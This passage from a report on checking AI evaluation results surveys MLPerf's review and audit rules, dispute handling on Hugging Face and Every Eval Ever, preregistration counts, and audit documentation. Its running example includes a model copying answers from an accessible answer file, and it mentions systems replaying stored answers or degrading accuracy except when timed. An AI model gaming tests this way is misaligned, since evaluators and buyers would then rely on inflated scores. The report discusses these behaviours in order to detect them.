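The audits take few resources, but they can miss things. If a fresh agent had a 1% chance of matching the score, 96 attempts would all fail 38% of the time. In the yacht and radar cases, part of the gap also arose because the software put eight measured values directly into the original agent's answer, while the fresh agents had to guess them. For the yacht data, those measurements alone raised the score from 0 to 0.30, and the agent's own predictions raised it further to 0.77.

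Two decisions improved after the researchers made changes. In the database case, they corrected a program that had misapplied a registered rule. In the bean case, they wrote a more lenient rule about stray files after seeing the second-stage scores. They report the original decision and rightly call the new passes exploratory.

None of these passes is a formal certificate, and the saved records are marked "formal_certificate_issued=false". For a certificate, an independent authority would have to approve the question beforehand, hold the sealed test, check where the records came from and countersign the decision. Anyone can replay the saved records and get the same decisions, but that doesn't show that the records are genuine. Evaluators would do well to adopt this rule and call a result provisional until someone else has checked it.

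### What each method leaves to trust

| Method | What a reader can check | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | Who signed the statement | The evaluator, for everything in it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave these outputs | That the model hadn't trained on the tasks; any tools and files it used |
| Sealed hardware | The named code, model and data gave this score | The chip's manufacturer; test code and data that outsiders can't see |
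| Publication record | The approval, the evidence and the page match | The people who approved it and decided what evidence to require |
| Discovery certification | The decision follows from the saved records | Whoever made the records; the provider's word on which model ran |

With every method, readers must also trust the choice of test. A valid proof or hardware report doesn't show how many times someone ran the test. Ning and colleagues require researchers to record every run they start, which would be easy to add to the other methods.

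For a model with public weights, a challenger can usually rerun the tasks, so computationally demanding proofs are mainly useful for closed models. The closed models that regulators worry about most are far larger than any model in these tests of zero-knowledge proofs and sealed hardware. South and colleagues' language models were about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and Schnabl and colleagues had to compress an eight-billion-parameter model to fit it in the hardware enclave.

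## How challenges work in operating benchmarks and result repositories

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. It gives some idea of how a challenge window works when companies have a financial stake in the result, which prototype tests can't show. Hardware companies use good MLPerf results to sell their products, and they get a fixed period before publication to object to one another's results. MLCommons, the industry association that runs MLPerf, specifies the process down to the hour in its rules.

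In MLPerf, each company tests its own system and its rivals check the results, so it isn't strictly third-party evaluation. It also measures speed, which is much easier to define than model safety. It is therefore close to a best case for challenges, and evaluators of AI models will probably have more trouble with them.

### From submission to publication

The 2024 version of the rules includes this sample schedule. The days can vary because each round needs its own schedule, agreed four weeks before submission.

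| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| A week before submission | Companies that are testing inference (running a finished model) receive random seeds for the test |
| Week 0, Friday | Companies submit everything by 1 pm, and all submitters get a summary of the results at 1:30 pm |
| Week 1 | Submitters examine one another's entries; objections and audit results are due by Friday night |
| Week 2 | Companies respond on Monday; the committee decides easy cases on Tuesday and the rest on Thursday |
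| Week 3 | The committee settles the scores on Tuesday; final code is due at 1 pm on Wednesday, which is also the last chance to withdraw |
| Week 4 | Companies brief the press under embargo from Monday; the results become public on Wednesday at 10 am |

MLPerf's whole process takes 26 days, but the period for filing objections lasts only a week. If there were a 10% chance each day that someone found an error, the chance of finding it within a week would be only 52%. MLPerf's reviewers should do better than that, because they are required to examine submissions and have detailed material to work from. Submitters provide their code, scripts, logs and system descriptions, and others should be able to reproduce the result from them. For products that aren't on sale yet, submitters can keep some software private and identify it by a checksum, so reviewers have less to examine.

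The random seeds help date the runs. In an inference test, MLPerf's own software sends queries to the system in a pattern that depends on the seed. A log from a run with the official seed can't be more than about a week old at submission, much as a lottery draw would show that the 500-task run came after the plan. Companies can practise with other seeds but mustn't tune their systems to a particular one.

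### Filing and answering an objection

Every submitter has to review at least one other company's entry. The organisers rank the entries by number of results and pair them in that order, so submitters with many results generally review each other. This avoids much of the verifier's dilemma, because reviewers have to check the entry whether or not they expect to find a problem. However, two companies that review each other could both decide to be lenient. Any other submitter can still object, and many would gain from a rival's lower score.

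A company objects by opening an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub that cites the lines of code and the rule they break. A label shows which company is objecting, and other companies can add their own labels to the same issue. A company removes its label if its objection turns out to be wrong. The organisers close any issue that has no objectors left at the deadline.

Objectors don't post a deposit. MLPerf limits frivolous objections by requiring specifics and by telling reviewers to try to settle the matter directly with the other company. Only submitters can object at this stage, so the process doesn't need to deter anonymous objectors. Under the rules, the review exists to ensure fairness, not "to litigate details in an effort to disqualify competitors", which suggests that someone has tried to use it that way.

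The challenged company can accept the objection and start on a fix. Otherwise the committee decides whether to uphold the objection, and if it does, it gives some guidance on what would count as a fix. The objector then checks the new code. If they still disagree, the committee can accept the fix or ask the company to withdraw the result or move it to the "open" division.

MLPerf's "closed" division is for direct comparisons, so all submitters must use an equivalent model and the same quality target. The open division allows other models and methods, as long as the submitter documents the differences. Moving a result from the closed division to the open one preserves the measurement but weakens the claim it supports. AI evaluators could do something similar with the 404 successes in the 500-task example, by reporting them as a score obtained while an answer file was accessible.

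The revision phase is harder to copy. A company that fixes its code and measures the speed again will get about the same number each time, but pass rates are noisier. The model with a true success rate of 78% passed about 15% of the time in a single run. If its developer could get a rerun after a fail by objecting to something, the chance of a pass would rise to about 28%. The operator of a register that allows reruns should state beforehand what justifies one, and apply the same rule to passes and fails.

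### Why competitors vote on their own cases

The review committee consists of the chairs of the relevant working groups, MLCommons's executive director and board president, and a representative of each submitter. It tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, each submitting company gets one vote, and a simple majority decides between two options. Committee members who haven't submitted anything vote only to break a tie. If none of them is able and willing to vote, a random number generator breaks the tie.

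A company can vote on an objection to its own entry. MLCommons describes this as a practical response to its competitors also having a vote. If the company had to abstain, the only voters left would be firms that might gain from its disqualification. The committee votes openly, so other members can see if a company always sides against a rival.

This arrangement seems sensible as long as the voters' interests differ. The first MLPerf inference round had 14 submitters, so one company's vote on its own case could rarely decide the outcome. A company and its subsidiaries share a single vote. However, a chip maker and an independent server maker that uses its chips can each vote, and both may gain from the same result.

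It would be riskier to let AI developers judge one another in this way. The few frontier developers compete over individual results, but they all benefit from lenient tests. A hospital buying the software would have no vote. An AI register could let rivals file objections, since competition gives them a reason to look for errors, and leave the decision to people who don't sell models.

### What happens behind closed doors

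The public doesn't see the results or code during the review. The committee's agenda, deliberations and votes stay confidential afterwards, but members may describe a decision in general terms if it shows that a rule needs changing. The rules don't explain the secrecy, but the obvious reason is that entries can include unreleased products and private code, which companies wouldn't show to rivals if the details might leak.

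Outsiders can't learn much from the disputes because MLCommons keeps the submissions and objections in a private repository, which it eventually deletes once the next relevant round is public or discontinued. A company can also withdraw some or all of its results in week 3, after seeing how its rivals did, and the schedule doesn't require a reason. Some published rounds may therefore look better than the full set of runs, just as an evaluator can look better by registering 20 plans and publishing one.

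Committee decisions officially set no precedent. If a decision reveals a gap in the rules, members are supposed to change the rules. After the committee voted on how to handle late submissions from some companies, the contributor arjunsuresh proposed new wording in the 2022 discussion *Late submissions restricted to only extraordinary circumstances* so that nobody could cite that vote in the next round. An Nvidia engineer replied that an earlier late submission had led to an "extremely contentious" review, and that members had written the existing deadline in response. Another comment cited the rule against precedents but expressed doubt that it would matter.

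Part of the trouble was that many submitters apparently didn't know the rule. As arjunsuresh observed, people are unlikely to vote to enforce a rule they hadn't heard of. A weakness of letting participants vote is that a majority can ignore what everyone agreed to before the results were known.

The participants also drafted a clause for companies that couldn't upload their files because the checking software was broken. The company would email the other submitters a hash of its file before the deadline, so that it couldn't improve the entry while waiting for a repair. This is the same commitment that PRML makes for a pass mark, but it needs no special format. The 2024 rules don't contain the clause. They allow a one-hour grace period, to be advertised "as little as possible", and up to 72 hours for disasters such as hurricanes.

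### How the 2% rule treats small errors

The committee can waive a correction if the errors change performance by less than 2% in total and don't affect the ranking of competitors. If the limit applied to each error separately, a company could break five rules and gain 1.5% from each. Even with a waiver, the company must fix the problem in future submissions.

In the 500-task example, 2% of the 404 reported successes is about eight tasks. The 14 copied answers make up 3.5%, so the evaluator would have to remove them. An error of five tasks is only 1.2%, but it would lower the score to 399, which is a fail. A percentage limit for AI evaluations therefore needs an extra condition: any error that changes the verdict is material, however small. MLPerf's condition about rankings has the same purpose.

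### The audit

Objectors work mainly from the submitted files, while an auditor can use the machine. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes the audit process for inference results. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and connects to the system remotely. If a direct connection isn't possible, the company shares its screen and types the commands the auditor dictates. The audit takes at least four hours and can take several days.

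The auditor first checks that the processor, memory, network hardware and software match what the company reported, and that the code is what it submitted. The company has to explain any discrepancy in writing. The guidelines also require the audited system to be available to customers, which excludes prototypes. The company shows availability with evidence such as pricing and a shipment to at least one outside buyer.

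The auditor then picks some benchmarks to rerun, by choice or at random, and could ask for all of them. The company should not choose them, since it would know which results were weakest. The new result should be within 2% of the submitted one, MLPerf's conventional threshold for a material difference. The run must also meet the accuracy target, because a system could otherwise gain speed by giving worse answers.

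A 2% tolerance would be far too strict for a rerun of the 500-task test on fresh tasks. If the true success rate were 80%, two honestly conducted runs would differ by more than eight successes about half the time.

The auditor can also ask for compliance tests. One compares answers from the speed test with those from a separate accuracy run, which would reveal a system that sacrificed accuracy only when it was being timed. Another repeats the same queries, where an unusual speedup would suggest that the system was reusing stored answers.

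During the code inspection, the company explains how it prepares the data, changes the model and makes it run faster. Jiang describes a test for stored answers at this stage, in which the auditor asks the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that uses the model to produce its answers should then run at a similar speed but give bad answers. If the answers are still good, they probably aren't coming from the model.

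AI evaluators could borrow the idea by changing a few facts in each task so that the right answer changes too. A model that had memorised the old answers would keep giving them.

### Objections after publication

MLPerf results and code become public at the end of the round, so many more people can look for mistakes, but only MLCommons members can formally object. They do so by emailing a working group chair. A panel of at least four chairs screens the objection and gives reasons if it rejects it. Otherwise, it appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the submitter's response. The panel then answers the objector or investigates further. The rules set no deadline for these steps.

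The standard for a violation also rises after publication. The submission must have broken the rules, and the fix must reduce performance by more than 5% in total. A 3.5% error, like the 14 copied answers, would normally need fixing if a rival found it during the review but wouldn't meet the standard a month later. This gives rivals a reason to object early, and hardware buyers probably don't care much about a 3.5% difference in speed. But in the 500-task example, the same error turns a fail into a pass. An AI register should keep correcting such errors for as long as anyone relies on the result.

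MLCommons also controls what companies can say about their results, because it owns the MLPerf trademark. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to label a result "unverified" if it hasn't gone through the review. They also forbid comparisons between MLPerf results and those from other tests. Anyone, including nonmembers, can report a misleading claim, and the company has three business days after MLCommons notifies it to take the claim down. Repeat offenders risk a ban from future rounds or a permanent mark of non-compliance on their results.

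Most evaluation registers lack this useful power. Many of the worst errors in AI evaluation happen when people draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score. A register that owned the name of its badge could at least stop sellers from using the name to support a claim the test didn't cover.

### What the reviews have caught

The best public figures on challenges come from the first MLPerf inference round, in October 2019. Companies submitted about 180 results to the closed division. Reviewers found about 40 issues, including missed quality targets, responses that took too long and misread rules, and MLPerf released 166 of the results. Checking software found many of the issues, so only about three engineers had to review the submissions.

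Forty issues is a lot for entries from professional engineers who knew that rivals would read their code. This suggests that review before publication is worth the effort, though some of the issues may have been trivial, and a single result could have had several.

The results page for MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* warns that even published results are "sometimes modified". But a correction made during the review normally leaves no public record, so readers can't see which companies make the most mistakes or whether the same mistake keeps happening.

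### Hugging Face lets the model's author decide

Hugging Face has hardly any procedure for handling disputes. When an outsider proposes a score through a pull request, the score appears with a "community" label without waiting for the model's author to approve it, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), the post that launched the system. People can discuss the score in the request's thread. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the request.

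The party with the most to lose therefore makes the decision, and doesn't have to give a reason. In the 500-task example, the developer could remove the challenger's score of 390. Authors do need some protection, since anyone with an account can post a number without evidence, but a "disputed" label would protect them without hiding the score.

The author can also merge the request, which adds the score to the model's own files. The "community" label applies only to open requests, so merging removes it. An author could therefore merge the high scores and close the requests with low ones, leaving a flattering page where the outsiders' scores are no longer labeled. The software keeps a history of changes, but readers would have little reason to check it unless they suspected that something was missing.

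Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard, for instance because they don't believe its results, and the remaining models move up. This provides a check on authors who post invented scores on their own pages. However, it hides the model on every task in the benchmark and removes those results from the public view of the model's page, so a dispute about one task would also hide the model's scores on the others. Maintainers can restore a hidden model later, but the documentation mentions no appeal.

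Hugging Face's "verified" badge doesn't settle disputes either. As Hugging Face defines it, the badge shows only that the test ran with Inspect on the company's own machines. The company overstated this in its launch post when it wrote that the badges "prove that the results can be reproduced". A rerun could still give a different score, and a model could copy from an answer file on those machines as easily as anywhere else. The documentation also lets authors close requests, with no exception for verified scores.

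"Verified" has at least two other meanings in this field. For MLCommons, a verified MLPerf result is one that passed its review. The checkmark described in EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* only ties a result to an organisation's account. A buyer who sees "verified" beside a score needs to find out which meaning applies, because only the MLPerf review involves other people trying to find mistakes.

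### Every Eval Ever keeps both versions

Every Eval Ever leaves accepted records in place, even when they contain mistakes. For a small mistake, such as a typo in a model's name, Batzner and colleagues describe linking the original and corrected records to each other. If the source data was faulty or someone submitted a record in error, maintainers mark the record as retracted and add a brief reason, but keep it so that people can repeat earlier analyses that used it.

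Users can open an issue when the metadata can't explain a conflict. Maintainers may ask the contributor for more information, flag the record as disputed, or mark it as superseded if there is a clear error. They don't choose between valid runs, as with the two LLaMA scores.

Batzner and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A contributor copies scores from a public leaderboard for AI agents, and the records pass validation. The agent's developers then complain that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the test software and that the current version gives lower scores. Another contributor wants to keep the original records because they accurately show what the leaderboard reported at the time.

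Both sides agree on the facts, so checking the record again wouldn't help. The maintainers keep the record, flag it as disputed, link to the discussion, and invite the developers to submit a new record from the current software. They then note the outcome in the change log. Readers can see both scores and why they differ.

The developers in this example are asking for a lower score, but developers will more often contest a score they think is too low. The procedure would be the same, but the replacement would then come from developers who wanted a higher score, and nobody else would have to rerun the test. If the developers never submitted a new record, the old one could stay disputed indefinitely.

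The flag is also easy to miss. Maintainers put it among the "additional details", so a program that ranks models will keep using the contested score unless its author knew to check there. Adding a flag or a link also changes the record's file, so a saved hash of the original would no longer match, even though the score was the same. It would be cleaner to leave the original file unchanged and store the flags in a separate signed file.

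Corrections may not reach copies on other sites. If someone has posted a score from a record to Hugging Face and a new record supersedes the original, the old score could stay on the model's page until someone replaces it. The EvalEval Coalition's converter would flag the corrected score as a conflict, but only after someone ran the converter again. The two systems do complement each other in one respect, because a developer who closes a request on Hugging Face can't remove the full record from Every Eval Ever.

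This process is still a proposal. When Batzner and colleagues described it in June 2026, nobody had yet disputed a contribution, and they expected to adapt the process once somebody did.

### Comparing the procedures

| System | Who may object | Who decides | What the public can still see | Deadline for objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, before publication | Companies in that round | The same companies, by consensus or vote | Only the results that survive | One week |
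| MLPerf, after publication | Any MLCommons member | A panel of at least four chairs | The published code and results, but not the investigator's report | None stated |
| Hugging Face, community scores | Anyone, in the request's thread | The model's author | The repository's history | None |
| Hugging Face, leaderboards | No formal process | The benchmark's maintainers | The remaining models, re-ranked | None |
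| Every Eval Ever | Anyone who opens an issue | Maintainers, who don't choose between valid runs | The original, any flag and any correction | None |

Of these benchmarks and repositories, only MLPerf decides challenges by a fixed date. The open repositories don't need a deadline, because researchers using their scores can wait or leave out the disputed ones. But a regulator deciding whether a model can go on sale next month can't rely on a score that may stay disputed indefinitely. Every Eval Ever keeps by far the best public record of a disagreement, and MLPerf could publish a summary of each upheld objection without revealing anyone's private code.

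MLPerf also shows that direct competitors can file, answer and settle objections in under four weeks, and will keep doing so. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks the two people who led the review for that year's April release. Participants mainly need to commit engineers' time and be willing to show rivals their code. Sharing may be much harder for AI developers if the equivalent of that code is model weights or dangerous test tasks.

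### Why nobody knows how many errors escape

The number of errors that reviewers find depends on how many there are and how hard the reviewers look. MLPerf's first inference round produced about 40 issues from about 180 results, while Every Eval Ever had no disputes over more than 200,000. MLPerf submitters had to read a competitor's code, whereas most entries in Every Eval Ever have probably never had a critical reader, so its lack of disputes doesn't mean that its results contain fewer errors.

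A low count in a later MLPerf round would be just as ambiguous, because companies might have learned the rules, or reviewers might have become tired or friendly.

One way to estimate how many errors remain undetected is to have two reviewers check the same results separately and compare their findings. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 10, and 5 errors appear in both lists. The second reviewer found a quarter of the first reviewer's errors, so they probably found about a quarter of all the errors, which suggests a total of about 40. Together the reviewers found 25, so about 15 remain undetected.

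This calculation wouldn't work with MLPerf's objections, because companies can see one another's objections and add their names to them. Reviewers would have to file privately before comparing objections. Even then, the estimate would be too low if the reviewers used the same software or tended to notice the same obvious mistakes. Planting errors would help, as long as some were as hard to spot as a leftover answer file.

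## How often criteria are registered in advance, and what registration changes

MLPerf's reviewers check each entry against rules that everyone agreed on beforehand. Readers of ordinary AI evaluations usually can't tell whether the evaluator set any rules before the run. Three counts from 2026 give some idea of how much evaluators disclose. There is less evidence on whether registration changes results, and most of it comes from medicine.

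### What the Evaluation Cards counts measure

By 4 June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had applied Evaluation Cards, their system for displaying scores with warnings, to 101,955 results (101,843 in their abstract) from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their software took the results from Every Eval Ever and matched them where possible to benchmark descriptions that a language model had drafted from papers and Hugging Face pages. It counted a field as complete if it contained an entry.

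At an earlier stage, two human reviewers sorted 730 recommendations from papers on evaluation practice. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.865 to 0.895 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the list of what a good report should contain, but it doesn't show that the software can find those items.

| Field | Share with an entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 100% |
| Temperature | 6.1% |
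| Limit on output length | 4.4% |
| Agent's plan and limits (agent tests only) | 0% |
| Link to a preregistration | 0.0% |
| Whether it is still maintained | 0.0% |

The rates for temperature, output length and agents are shares of model-benchmark-metric combinations, while the other rates are shares of benchmarks. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers filled in none.

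The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, or three fields out of 28. The score is low mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description, and without one the software leaves most fields blank. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. Even a benchmark that its creators documented thoroughly could be in the second group.

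The rules for checking settings have also changed since June. According to EvalEval's *How the four signals are computed*, the site now checks up to eight items, such as the harness version and the number of attempts, and counts an item as disclosed if it appears in any of several fields. The June paper found that 96.5% of combinations lacked at least one required setting, but that figure isn't comparable with newer ones from the site.

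### Why 0.0% doesn't mean that nobody registered

The paper reports 0.0% for preregistration across 635 benchmarks, which means exactly zero, since a single entry would have appeared as 0.2%. But neither Every Eval Ever nor the benchmark descriptions have a field for a preregistration link, so the software would have found one only if somebody had supplied it separately. The zero therefore doesn't show that no benchmark was preregistered, just as the 0.0% for maintenance status, which has the same problem, doesn't show that every benchmark has been abandoned. These two fields probably also explain why well-described benchmarks score 93% (26 out of 28).

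Each benchmark also has only one such field, whereas evaluators register plans for particular runs. One benchmark, MMLU-Pro, had 5,079 results from eight organisations, and a single link could hardly cover them all. Reuel and colleagues intend to connect the cards to PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, only once a working system for it exists.

An empty field therefore means only that nobody entered a link. A registration may still exist, and nobody may have looked for one. Reuel and colleagues had registered the protocol for their own literature review.

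The page for Falsify, the program that creates PRML commitments, still cites the zero as independent evidence of the problem the program addresses. Preregistration of AI evaluations is probably rare, but the zero is poor evidence of that.

### Pass thresholds in Singapore's case studies

The second count comes from Cüneyt Öztürk, who created PRML. He read all 29 case studies published in the 2025 and 2026 rounds of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that have built AI applications with specialist testers. In his funding appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, he reports that a reader could work out the rule separating good results from bad in only three case studies, and that only one gave an explicit number.

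The organisers had asked for this information. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) lists "Interpretation/thresholds", meaning how participants decided what counted as a good result, among the details they should publish. The overview dates from around July 2025, after a pilot with 17 companies, so if the 29 case studies include the pilot's, some participants may have followed earlier instructions.

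The same overview says the test results stay confidential, so a reader who found a threshold usually couldn't check whether the application had met it. An unpublished threshold could also exist in a private plan between the company and the tester. A threshold in a case study written after the test may also have been chosen after it. The count covers only what participants published, which may differ from what they decided in advance.

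Öztürk has an interest in a low number because he was asking for up to $25,000 to develop PRML, and his company was discussing paid pilots. He was also apparently the only person who classified the documents. But he published his classification of each one, so anyone can dispute it, and the conclusion doesn't depend on a few borderline classifications. If a second reader found rules in three more case studies, the total would still be only 6 of 29.

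He has already corrected his claim that the single numeric threshold existed because a New York City law required it. The law requires a bias audit and its disclosure, but the 80% threshold comes from a federal guideline that auditors customarily apply.

### Test dates and settings in academic papers

The largest count, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), covers academic research. It searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Its automated check identified 18,574 of the 112,303 candidates as papers that evaluate a model. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

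Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text included the date of the test. Even if researchers had registered a plan for every test, readers could have compared the plan's date with the stated test date only in those papers.

Settings were nearly as hard to find. Many newer models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Among papers on such models, 21.2% disclosed in the full text which setting the researchers used, but only 2.2% did so in the abstract, which is all that many people read. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

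Gringras and Salahshoor also found that, on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, they had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the lag, or researchers careful enough to give a date also tend to test newer models.

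The researchers registered the audit in advance, so readers can see that one of its three confirmatory predictions found no support. They also use the findings to argue for their own 13-item reporting checklist, but the shares of papers that give a date or a setting would be worrying even without the checklist.

### Registering a plan for a model that isn't out yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a way to ensure that researchers plan an analysis before seeing its results. It is meant to prevent p-hacking, where researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Ordinary registration doesn't prevent this with a language model, because a researcher can try dozens of prompts and then register the one that worked.

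In their protocol, researchers finalize the procedure using current models and register it, along with a precise rule for which future models qualify. They then run it on the first qualifying model released. The researchers couldn't have had that model when they made the plan, just as they couldn't have had the result of a future lottery draw used to select the 500 tasks.

To see whether this works, Thomas and colleagues picked two tasks where the true answer was known:

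- A model labelled 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero. The researchers counted a result of 3% or more as a false finding.
- A model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a result of 53% or more counted as a false finding.

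They ran both tasks in 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness and the number of items per request. They tested 14 models released before they registered the study on 25 March 2026 and six released afterwards. Whenever a configuration gave a false finding, they checked whether it gave one again on the next model.

| Comparison | False findings | Gone on the next model |
|---|---|---|
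| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| First model after registration, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The last row is the registered test, and its seven cases are also in the other two rows. The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the food diaries to create a real difference, a run on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run on the same model. The wait for the next release was also short, averaging 14.5 days.

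There may have been few clever prompts to begin with, so the food diary result is not evidence that they fail to transfer.

A model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the published results, configurations reached 53% in 44 of 184 usable cases, or 24%. Configurations that reached 53% on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time, barely above the overall 24%. Most of these false findings were therefore probably due to chance. Only two of the 44 reached the 59% threshold that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance.

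In the peer reviews, by contrast, configurations gave a false finding in 12% of all cases, but in 26% of cases where they had given one on the previous model. Evidently, some configurations that give a false finding on one model are more likely to give one on the next.

A fresh run removes most false findings either way, which is the purpose of registration. But about a quarter still pass, so a researcher could register three dubious plans and publish whichever one worked. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 60%. The protocol therefore needs a complete list of registrations as much as PRML does.

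The registration also lets readers spot a small departure from the plan. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the researchers registered, and it wasn't on their registered list of earlier models. They included it anyway and say that this doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven false findings in the registered test come from GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.3, the model before it, there would have been five, and all five would have disappeared on the next model. Including GPT-5.4 didn't make the result look better, but readers can tell only because the list and the full results are public.

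Outside evaluators can't copy the protocol directly. Thomas and colleagues use the model as a tool for labelling text, so they can replace one model with another, but an evaluator who has to report on a particular model can't test its successor instead. The evaluator could still register the 500-task plan before getting access to the model, with a rule for which release it covers. The release date would show that the plan came first if the model was tested after public release, but for a test before release, readers would need the developer to confirm when access began.

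This study used the 11 configurations in place of a real dishonest researcher, so it can't show whether people behave differently when they know others can read their plan.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has more experience with registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

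The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Researchers in the later trials had to declare their main outcome there in advance, while those in the earlier trials had more freedom to choose it after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin think this may have contributed to the drop. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If they had been free to present that as the main outcome, the share of positive trials would have been between 48% and 56%, close to the earlier level.

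Other explanations are plausible. By the 2000s, patients in these trials were often already taking effective drugs, which left less room for a new one to help. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Standards for reporting trials became stricter in the same period, which could have reduced positive findings even without a register.

Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. Benefits are harder to show when a new drug is compared with an existing one instead of a placebo, but later trials didn't make that comparison more often. Industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result. Because the registered trials were also the later ones, Kaplan and Irvin couldn't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. The drop in positive results is so large that registration probably explains some of it, but nobody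 can tell how much from 55 trials.

Registration also doesn't prevent researchers from reporting a different main outcome from the one they registered. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials. Only 147 were properly registered, and in 46 of those (31%) the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one. The effect of the change could be judged in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. Readers could have found these changes, but only by comparing each paper with its registration.

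### The missing comparison in AI evaluation

No study appears to have compared registered AI evaluations with unregistered ones. The three counts cover what evaluators published, not whether the results were right, so even if registration is rare, they can't show whether it is badly needed or makes little difference.

A before-and-after comparison like Kaplan and Irvin's would be even harder to interpret in AI. Models improve so quickly that the share passing a fixed test would normally rise each year. If a regulator introduced a register in 2027 and more models passed in 2028, registration could still have prevented many false passes.

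A better comparison would use evaluations from the same months. A regulator or large buyer could choose at random which evaluators have to register their plans, then compare the verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 50% to 35%, it would need about 170 evaluations in each group. That would be a lot of safety tests, which are expensive, but not many evaluations for a company that buys AI products in bulk.

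The pass rate may also be the wrong measure. Nearly everyone involved in the heart trials presumably hoped for a benefit, but the developer and the evaluator in an AI safety test may want opposite results, so registration could either raise or lower the pass rate.

A smaller study could avoid this problem by following Mathieu and colleagues. Researchers would collect registered plans, apply their rules to the stored transcripts, and count how often the resulting verdict differs from the published one. In the 500-task example, they would check whether the evaluator had followed the plan's rules for copied answers and broken tasks. A few dozen evaluations would be enough to be informative, provided the evaluators had registered complete plans and kept their transcripts.

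## How auditors record their findings

The stored transcripts of the 500-task test show what the model did on each task, but only the auditor's notes can explain why 14 of the 404 successes don't count.

A complete note identifies the claim the auditor examined, the criteria they applied, the exact version of the system and the access they had to it. It describes the procedure and the evidence, including any evidence against the conclusion. It then gives the conclusion, how confident the auditor is in it, the names of the author and the reviewer, and the dates of their work. Auditors are probably most tempted to leave out the limits on their access and the evidence against their conclusion, since both make the conclusion look weaker.

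### From raw logs to the public summary

The raw logs are what the software recorded during the run, such as the transcripts and the scorer's output. Nobody should edit them. The working notes describe what the auditor did with the logs, including searches that found nothing. A finding is a specific fact the auditor established, such as that the model copied its answer in task 212. The final opinion is the auditor's answer to the question they took on, such as whether the published score is right. The public summary explains the opinion to people who will never see the other records.

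Errors can enter at any of these stages. An opinion can overstate a correct finding, and a summary can drop the opinion's most important qualification. Each record should therefore cite the record it relies on. Someone who doubts the corrected score of 390 should be able to trace it from the opinion to a list of 14 task numbers, and then to the 14 transcripts.

### What financial auditors have to write down

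The best-developed rules for audit files come from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US, sets its documentation rules in *AS 1215*. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets similar rules in *ISAE 3000 Revised*, which is a closer fit for AI evaluation because it covers assurance work other than audits of past accounts. ISAE 3000 will still apply to most other subjects after a separate standard for sustainability reports takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).

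Both standards require a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work can understand what the auditor did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. AS 1215 also requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. In the 500-task example, someone who has run similar evaluations but never seen this one should be able to work out from the file why the score is 390.

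Evaluators could copy several of the more specific American rules almost unchanged. An auditor who inspects a sample of documents has to identify them, for instance by recording that the sample was every 40th invoice starting with number 452. An AI auditor who reads a sample of transcripts should likewise record how they chose it, or nobody can tell whether they avoided inconvenient transcripts. Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their conclusion and show how they dealt with it. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should record the disagreement in the file.

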